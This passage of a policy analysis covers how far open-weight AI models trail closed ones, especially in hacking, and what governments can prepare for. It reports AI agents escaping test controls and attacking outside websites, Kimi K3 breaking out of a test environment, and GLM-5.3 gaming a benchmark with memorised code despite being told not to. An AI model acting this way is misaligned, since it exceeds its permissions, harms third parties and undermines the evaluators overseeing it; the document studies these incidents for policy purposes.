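How many months a score gap represents also depends on the period. Before the first reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a gap of 8 points would have meant a lag of 16 months.

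The gap in points measures how much worse the open-weight model is, which is useful to a buyer choosing between two models today, while the gap in months helps estimate when a new ability will become downloadable.

The gap is easier to picture in task length than in index points. Suppose the best closed model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and this length doubles every four months. A model that lags by *L* months would then complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 × 2^(−*L*/4) hours.

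| Lag | Length of task, compared with the leader's | Task the follower completes half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 59% | 9.5 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 8 hours |
| 7 months | 30% | 4.8 hours |
| 10 months | 18% | 2.8 hours |

The disagreement over whether the lag is four months or seven therefore matters a lot. In this example, a follower four months behind can do a full working day's task, while one seven months behind can do just over half of that. If task length doubled every seven months instead, a follower seven months behind could still do tasks half as long as the leader's.

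### The lag in hacking

The most detailed evidence on a single skill comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

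AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

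The open-weight models did worse on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new. V4-Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's range describes only the best open-weight model.

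Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the longer lag on the network is typical. In his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, he suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious. It has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

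Open-weight models were much cheaper to run, at the prices that their developers advertised:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt on the network, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

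An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but they add little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies' services, so its actual costs may have differed.

Epoch AI made its own estimate in October 2026, using a cyber-skills version of its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range and doesn't suggest that the gap kept shrinking after July.

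The lag is similar in at least one skill unrelated to hacking. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Whether developers train to the test

Training on tasks that resemble a public test, whether deliberately or because the test questions were in the training data, raises a model's score more than its ability. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, test scores make the lag look shorter than it is.

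In 2026, independent analysts compared how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with mostly private questions. They measured how long an open-weight model took to reach each score after a closed model first did. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. It had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. AISI found that the lag was shrinking, but only for hacking, and its comparison begins in 2025.

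The testing itself may explain some of the difference between public and private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and run open-weight models through other companies, whose versions sometimes work less well. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, a private set of difficult mathematics problems, and this may have helped its closed models. Both problems make the lag on private tests look longer than it is, though probably not by four months. Epoch AI also says that its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

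Kimi K3 is one model suspected of being tuned to the tests. Clark said in July that it came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual benchmarks, but he found it brittle in a way that suggested such tuning. He works for a competitor, and he was giving an impression, not a measurement.

The evidence about GLM-5.3 is firmer. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which Irregular, a security company, hid flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes the altered lines easy to spot by comparison. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code in training. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly wrote out remembered code after Irregular told it not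 to.

Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It distorts the measured lag only if some developers' models benefit from it more than others.

One way around the problem is to write new programs for each test. *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a test in which A Security, an Israeli company, generated web applications with 14 planted flaws and gave each model the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found about 12, and closed models from OpenAI and xAI found fewer. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85.

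This is good evidence that open-weight models can do useful security work on unfamiliar software, but weak evidence that they have caught up, since first and second place differed by a single flaw. The company also supplied the leads, so the models didn't have to work out where to look, and the test included no model from Anthropic.

A benchmark also stops showing a lag once the leading and trailing models both score near its maximum. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written. They also point out that R1 scored well but hardly anyone used it for paid work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. The same four-month lag can leave open models nearly useless for a job one year and good enough for it the next.

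### Effort and unreleased models

Better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning can improve a model's test results, and researchers call the search for these improvements elicitation. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone who holds the weights can also spend months adapting a model, which customers of a closed model can do only as far as the developer allows. For a determined user, the lag may therefore be shorter than the one AISI measured.

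Unreleased models can make Epoch's estimate of the lag too short. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. Epoch would count a lag of four months, but the company would have had the capability for seven months before an open-weight model matched it.

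Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without publishing its weights. The lag between Chinese and American laboratories may therefore be shorter than the lag between open-weight and closed models.

Whether to count unreleased models depends on who is making the comparison. A health ministry can't buy a model that exists only inside Anthropic, so it should compare the models on sale with those it can download. A government worried about what a few companies or their home states could do with advanced AI needs to know the longer gap that includes unreleased models, but nobody outside those companies can measure that gap.

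### Whether any open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. AISI tested it that month and found that it could exploit software flaws on its own, in tasks that would take professionals days. AISI counted the gains from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In July, it warned that the lag it had measured between open-weight and closed models did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps.

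One of the first claims that smaller models could match Anthropic's Mythos Preview came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find bugs. AISLE took code from the examples Anthropic had published and gave it to eight smaller models, some of them open-weight. According to The Decoder, all eight found a memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. But AISLE had given them the relevant piece of code. Finding the same flaw in an entire operating system, and then writing a working attack, is much harder.

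The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Z.ai released it in June, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, in July, was also far behind them in the joint British and American tests.

The case for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is much stronger. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, states that open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Its main evidence is a test in which models attack known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in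 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic has a motive to make its Chinese rivals' models look dangerous, but it also has a commercial reason not to say that a free model matches one of its own best models.

Other testers have also found GLM-5.3 strong, but their results don't establish that it equals Mythos Preview. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new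 flaw, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is.

Epoch's cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, but it is unclear what date that gap is measured from. If measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. If measured from October, when Epoch published the estimate, it matches those of March or April.

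GLM-5.3 has probably matched Mythos Preview at writing browser attacks, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but may still trail it in hacking as a whole. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, though Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its gains on cyber benchmarks as modest. None of these tests compares the general ability of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and the best open-weight models were still well behind the best closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late November.

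## Whether catastrophic risk stays at the frontier

A free Chinese model seems to have gained the ability to write working browser attacks about four months after a restricted American model did. Other dangers arise inside a company while it trains or tests a model that nobody else has. A state without a leading developer is exposed to both kinds of danger, but it can prepare much better for those that spread from one model to others than for those that start inside a company.

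### Fixed abilities and the moving frontier

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two things a government might want to control. A "fixed-capability" target is a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack a power grid. A "frontier" target is the most advanced models at any given time.

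Misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm, requires a model with a fixed level of capability. A terrorist who wants to black out a city needs a model good enough for the job and gains little from having the world's best. Toner writes that a capability that initially needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

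Loss of control means that an AI system does something its developers don't want and can't stop. The most capable models probably pose this risk first, since people can contain weaker systems more easily and use stronger ones to watch them. Automated AI research also starts with the leading developers, because they have the best models and the computing power for experiments. New abilities also appear first at these developers.

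Governments can at least locate frontier projects, which may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner therefore thinks export controls on chips can limit how many companies train frontier models, though they are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

### The preparation window

If a closed model first has a dangerous ability on date *T* and open-weight models lag by *L* months, the ability should become downloadable at about *T* + *L*. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" because people can use it to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. AISI likewise says that the lag in hacking gives defenders who have the best closed models a short time to act. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes harder as more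 companies develop AI, and that society should also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread.

For hacking, Toner suggests training the companies that run essential services, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological weapons, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers these only as illustrations. Most of these measures don't require a frontier model, so any state can start on them.

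Governments can lengthen the window by delaying the spread of an ability or by predicting it earlier. A forecast made *F* months before *T* gives *F* + *L* months to prepare. How much the extra time helps depends on how fast an organisation works. In the invented example below, three organisations start fixing the security flaws in their systems when the window opens.

| Organisation | Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Still unfixed after 4 months | Still unfixed after 7 months |
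| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software company | 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| Bank | 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| Hospital | 12 months | 79% | 67% |

Three more months would halve the bank's remaining flaws but do little for the hospital. If the hospital instead fixed flaws twice as fast, it would have 63% left after four months, fewer than with the extra time. This supports Toner's view that governments should put most of their effort into using the window well.

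She also thinks the disagreement with people who want strict, permanent controls is often smaller than it looks. When she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two and to worry at least as much about AI escaping control as about terrorists.

The window may still be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case, the danger would arrive before *T* + *L*, because attackers wouldn't need a new model.

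### The window for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

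In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the test had leaked into the training data, so it made a second one from 20 newer browser flaws. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

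OpenAI had already concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table adds AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months to both dates. The last column uses ten months, the top of the range AISI found in 2025.

| Starting date | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
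| 6 August 2026 | early December 2026 | early March 2027 | early June 2027 |
| 1 September 2026 | early January 2027 | early April 2027 | early July 2027 |

The September dates are the better guide because AISI measures the lag between one model's release and another's, and OpenAI had not yet released Astra in August. Those dates suggest that anyone might be able to download a model with Astra's hacking ability in early 2027.

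AISI's warning against extrapolating the lag it measured applies to these dates. It measured the lag only against closed models released up to February 2026, and Astra came after the larger jumps that followed. The Critical level can also require a model to carry out a whole attack by itself, and open-weight models lagged further behind on AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks.

Some Chinese developers now also limit their models' hacking skills. The journalists Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent reduced these skills in Hy4 before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai instead reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights. The founder of a Chinese AI safety company told the journalists that removing hacking material from the training data makes misuse harder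 but can't eliminate it. The window also closes when the least cautious capable developer publishes a model, however careful the others are.

The main reason to take the early dates seriously is that GLM-5.3 appears to have matched Mythos Preview at browser attacks about when the lag implied it would. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but a government that waits for a second may have no time left to prepare.

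### What attackers have done with DeepSeek's models

The clearest evidence of misuse is a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike made public in October 2026. A Chinese-linked espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

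Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a free program that turns a language model into a hacking tool. ARTEX lets the model run commands, divides an attack into tasks for several agents, and keeps a shared record of what they discover. The group ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model, but also on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

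CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140, a figure the company gave to CyberScoop. It includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of ARTEX's commands may have achieved nothing, though.

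The agents mostly used familiar methods. In an attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used them to read officials' mail. The organisation had probably not changed the keys since 2022. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher who sees no evidence yet of hacking without any human control.

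In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. ARTEX's developer had taken the code down in October after learning of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version continued to spread. The alert also covered attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

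These acts of espionage and data theft are serious crimes, but they are not catastrophes on the scale of a prolonged national blackout. They show that AI greatly increases how much an experienced group can do. The FBI's claim about inexperienced attackers is more worrying, but the Vapor Panda campaign doesn't support it, since the operator was evidently skilled. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and cautioned against treating that as proof of safety. Their observation still seems true, and their caution still applies.

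ARTEX, which first appeared in August 2026, also illustrates the problem with *T* + *L*. It made existing models more useful to attackers without anyone training a new one.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons could do far more damage than the hacking seen so far, but making one requires physical work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and needs practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Governments can intervene at those steps whether or not AI has made the information easier to find.

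The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the whole series, so AI made no detectable difference.

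That is about four people against five, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial is relevant to open-weight models because they have since caught up with the general ability of the models it used. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, which came out as the trial was ending. If Kimi K2.6 is as good at biology as its general score suggests, the result is some reassurance about models that anyone could download by the spring of 2026. It provides little evidence about the stronger ones released since then.

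OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took that warning to mean the preparation window for this danger had already opened. The trial suggests there was more time than she feared, but governments have no reason to delay measures such as DNA screening, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

### How much an open release adds

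A fair assessment of an open-weight model considers its marginal risk, which is the harm that follows from its release minus the harm that would have happened without it. Attackers can already use closed models, older open-weight ones and ordinary hacking software.

Hackers also use closed models. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that a company selling hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. iTnews notes that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

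Still, most attackers who use ARTEX choose Chinese models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate because they are capable and cheap and have no noticeable safeguards when the user claims to be testing security. An analyst at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told NDTV that hackers also want Western models but have to work much harder to get around their safeguards. By contrast, AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks but usually complied after a few repeated requests.

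Not all of these reasons are about open weights. An attacker can download DeepSeek's model or pay for a service that runs it. If the attacker uses DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could add safeguards or close the account, whether or not the weights are public. Nobody can do either if the attacker runs a copy. So the evidence on ARTEX shows that poorly protected models attract attackers, but it doesn't show how much of the harm DeepSeek would have prevented by keeping its weights private.

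The marginal risk of one release also depends on what other developers are about to do. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, withholding this one gives defenders only two more months. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the capability becomes public as soon as any of them develops it.

Comparing each model only with the previous one has a similar flaw. Suppose each release increases the number of successful attacks by 10%. A developer could call each increase small, but after eight releases the number would have more than doubled. A government therefore needs to compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the last release.

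The Knight First Amendment Institute essay doubts that restrictions are worthwhile. It estimates that open-weight models and commercial services are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions could gain only that much time. To enforce them for longer, governments would have to license releases and control access to capable models, and the controls would have to grow stricter as training got cheaper. This is a strong objection to permanent restrictions but a weaker one to a short delay, which the essay accepts can be useful if defenders have a plan for using the time.

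### Whether attackers can afford the computing power

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because others can't afford to run or fine-tune them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in the answer. TeamT5's researchers also believe that Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers, and had not recorded an attack that used it.

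In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices in AISI's July tests, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $640 with GLM-5.2 and $1,200 with Anthropic's Opus models. The actual bill depends on the version of DeepSeek and on how much text the agents wrote, but even $1,200 is trivial to an intelligence service.

Kimi K3 costs more to run, though perhaps less than hackers assume. Renting the recommended 64 accelerators for an 11-day campaign would cost about $34,000 at $2 an hour each, and the hackers would also have to set them up. The company that used ChatGPT in its attack charged customers between $44,500 and $74,000 for hacking software. A group that can pay that much could probably afford to rent Kimi K3 for a campaign, but a lone teenager probably couldn't.

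Some attackers avoid the cost. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's security researchers found a campaign in which thieves stole the keys customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to search for more keys.

Computing costs therefore delay amateurs from gaining a dangerous ability, but do not keep it from states and organised criminals. Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards match the abilities of frontier models within about a year. If this also holds for hacking, an amateur could run a model with Astra's abilities at home by the autumn of 2027.

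### Whether defenders gain as much

The same models also help defenders. Free programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed unaided human researchers for years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that these programs made software safer because defenders could use them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. Tse and colleagues add that defenders who run open-weight models themselves can respond to attacks faster.

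One difficulty is that defenders have to be more careful than attackers. A security agent that strays outside its instructions may damage systems that its owner has no permission to touch, which an attacker has little reason to care about. In A Security's November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

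The other difficulty is that someone still has to repair a flaw after it is found. A large software company can act on a report within days, but a school may have nobody to make the repair. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the transition will not be smooth. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites before defences improved.

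A defender with a newer model than the attacker has a further advantage. Some people conclude that whoever leads can always protect everyone else. Toner thinks this works in some cases but prefers to treat it as one part of preparation. Someone still has to give defenders the leading model, and they have to use it before attackers catch up.

### What happened inside the leading developers

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that models had got around security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. In OpenAI's case, agents taking a hacking test compromised Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this incident and the early evidence about Astra to growing risks from increasingly capable models, and said both had made stronger safeguards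 during training more urgent.

OpenAI now distinguishes two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take harmful actions by itself. The company says the second danger exists during development as well as after release. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, held back a larger run until 28 August, and added monitoring that can stop an agent.

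OpenAI also built a test based on the incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original task, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated test by the company that was about to sell the model.

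These incidents caused limited harm, and none involved a system its developer permanently failed to stop. They are still relevant to loss of control because the models did things their developers had neither requested nor expected. Restricting open weights would not have prevented this behavior.

An open-weight model could behave the same way once it is capable enough. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. It might, though, because OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second defence when a model's training fails, and the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor the copies. Kimi K3 has already broken out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

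### What a state without a frontier developer can do

Hacking is the risk that such a state can do most about, and it already has reason to. The security company Kaspersky found Chinese-speaking attackers using an AI-driven program against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers controlled the most powerful accounts on the network within three to four days of installing the program, Help Net Security reports. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* relays CrowdStrike's advice to replace keys after any suspected leak, including those in old backups, and to update internet-connected equipment. Following this advice would have stopped the attack on the Greek government's mail as CrowdStrike described it.

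Undiscovered flaws are harder to deal with. OpenAI is giving access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. A ministry outside these groups has to hope that its software suppliers are included. It may face the attacks on the same day as everyone else, with less chance to prepare.

A state can also regulate its own laboratories and DNA suppliers and stockpile medical equipment. But an epidemic that begins abroad will cross its borders, so its safety depends partly on how well other countries do the same.

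A government's own use of AI creates a further risk, which it can manage directly. If many public services run on one open-weight model, a flaw in that model affects all of them at once. The government can use different models for essential services and retest each one after changing it, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards.

A state without a frontier developer has much less influence over a training run in California or Hangzhou. Good network security would help against escaped agents like those of 2026, which hacked into other systems. Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than people, because no society has ever had to. To reduce that danger, the state has to persuade the governments and companies that control the leading models, using whatever it has that they need.

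## What governments changed after DeepSeek's release in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a month, South Korea had enlarged its computing plans and India had invited companies to build national models. Ministers in both countries talked about DeepSeek when they announced these steps. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and Singapore changed less, partly because they had made most of their plans before R1 appeared.

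### Blocking the app but not the model

Several governments reacted first to the privacy risk. South Korea blocked DeepSeek on government devices on 6 February 2025, following Australia and Taiwan. Ministry sources told the news agency Yonhap that officials were worried about how the company collected user data (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). Canada restricted the app on government phones the same week, and Italy's data protection authority had already ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in mid-February at the privacy regulator's request and restored them in late April.

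These worries concern DeepSeek's own service, not the weights, so a government can ban the app and still run the model on its own machines. On 30 January, a week before the Korean block, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's model on domestic servers after security checks so that Indian developers could work with it.

Security checks can't remove every doubt about a model. Siddharth Yadav, a fellow at the think tank ORF Middle East, warns that a model with a free licence may still have hidden back doors or bias. He thinks a buyer who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one exchanges one kind of dependence for another.

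### South Korea speeds up

South Korea is the clearest case of a government changing its plans because of DeepSeek, though some of what it announced afterwards had been planned before. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, the science ministry said it would spend 49.8 billion won (about $35 million) that year on a national AI computing centre, to be built with private companies, and 1 trillion won over seven years from 2026 on research into general-purpose AI. It also promised a wider strategy for computing infrastructure by the end of March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *50 Billion Won 'AI Computing Center' Construction... Data Center Regulation Relaxation* (2025).

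After R1, many Korean politicians and executives thought the government was moving too slowly on AI. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock" on 4 February. Ha Jungwoo of Naver, the country's largest internet company, told the meeting that the government wanted 30,000 GPUs by 2030 but needed to move faster, as The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought* reported. At a separate meeting with a government ministry, developers including Naver, LG and SK Telecom called DeepSeek's progress "both a crisis and opportunities", according to The Korea Times (2025).

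The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, presented the new strategy on 20 February. The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* describes it as the computing plan already due by March, "now broadened in response to the DeepSeek shock". The government would obtain 10,000 GPUs in 2025 and 18,000 by the middle of 2026. *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'* (Jie, 2025) reports that Choi also announced a 2 trillion won computing centre and the 1 trillion won research project, but both were already in the January plan in some form.

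South Korea's main addition was the "World Best LLM" project, in which the government would choose a national team of companies to build a language model. An official said companies were taking too long by working separately. The team could train a new model or improve an existing Korean one, such as LG's Exaone, and the state would help with GPUs, data and salaries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models*.

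DeepSeek is only one explanation for what followed. In June 2025, South Korea elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung, who had campaigned on a promise of 100 trillion won in public and private AI investment. The ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project the same month, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Any new president might have wanted such a project without DeepSeek, but its release had made the goal easier to defend.

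In August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, with a budget of 200 billion won (about $145 million), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG*. The support was mostly resources for training models. The government lent GPUs to three of the teams, bought about 10 billion won worth of data for all five and added broadcast video worth another 20 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

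### How the Korean contest turned out

By August 2026 four teams remained, and the ministry eliminated one more. It scored the teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. The users' opinions affected the result most, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

The contest, which the ministry had set up to get close to the frontier, eliminated Motif Technologies even though it had the highest score of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis index, at 47 points. People found Motif's model less useful, and its rivals had done more to get their models used. Upstage had connected its model to Korean web portals and run it on Korean chips, and SK Telecom had supplied a model for use in defence.

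All four were far from the target of 95% of the best score. Anthropic's Claude Opus led with 63 points, and Motif had reached 75% of that. A model with three-quarters of the points isn't necessarily three-quarters as useful, but the ministry itself used the index to show how large the gap was.

The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, defended the contest, arguing that South Korea had been badly short of GPUs a year earlier, that few of its companies were trying to build their own models, and that the contest had helped a Korean model reach third place in the Artificial Analysis rankings. He also asked, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" His defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the ministry had set its goal relative to the leaders and should have expected them to keep improving.

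In October the ministry split the effort in two, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The existing contest will continue, with more attention to industry and practical uses, and will choose its last two teams in February 2027. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that a separate frontier programme is due to begin in March, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in next year's proposed budget. Critics asked how the new programme would differ from the old one, which had also aimed close to the frontier.

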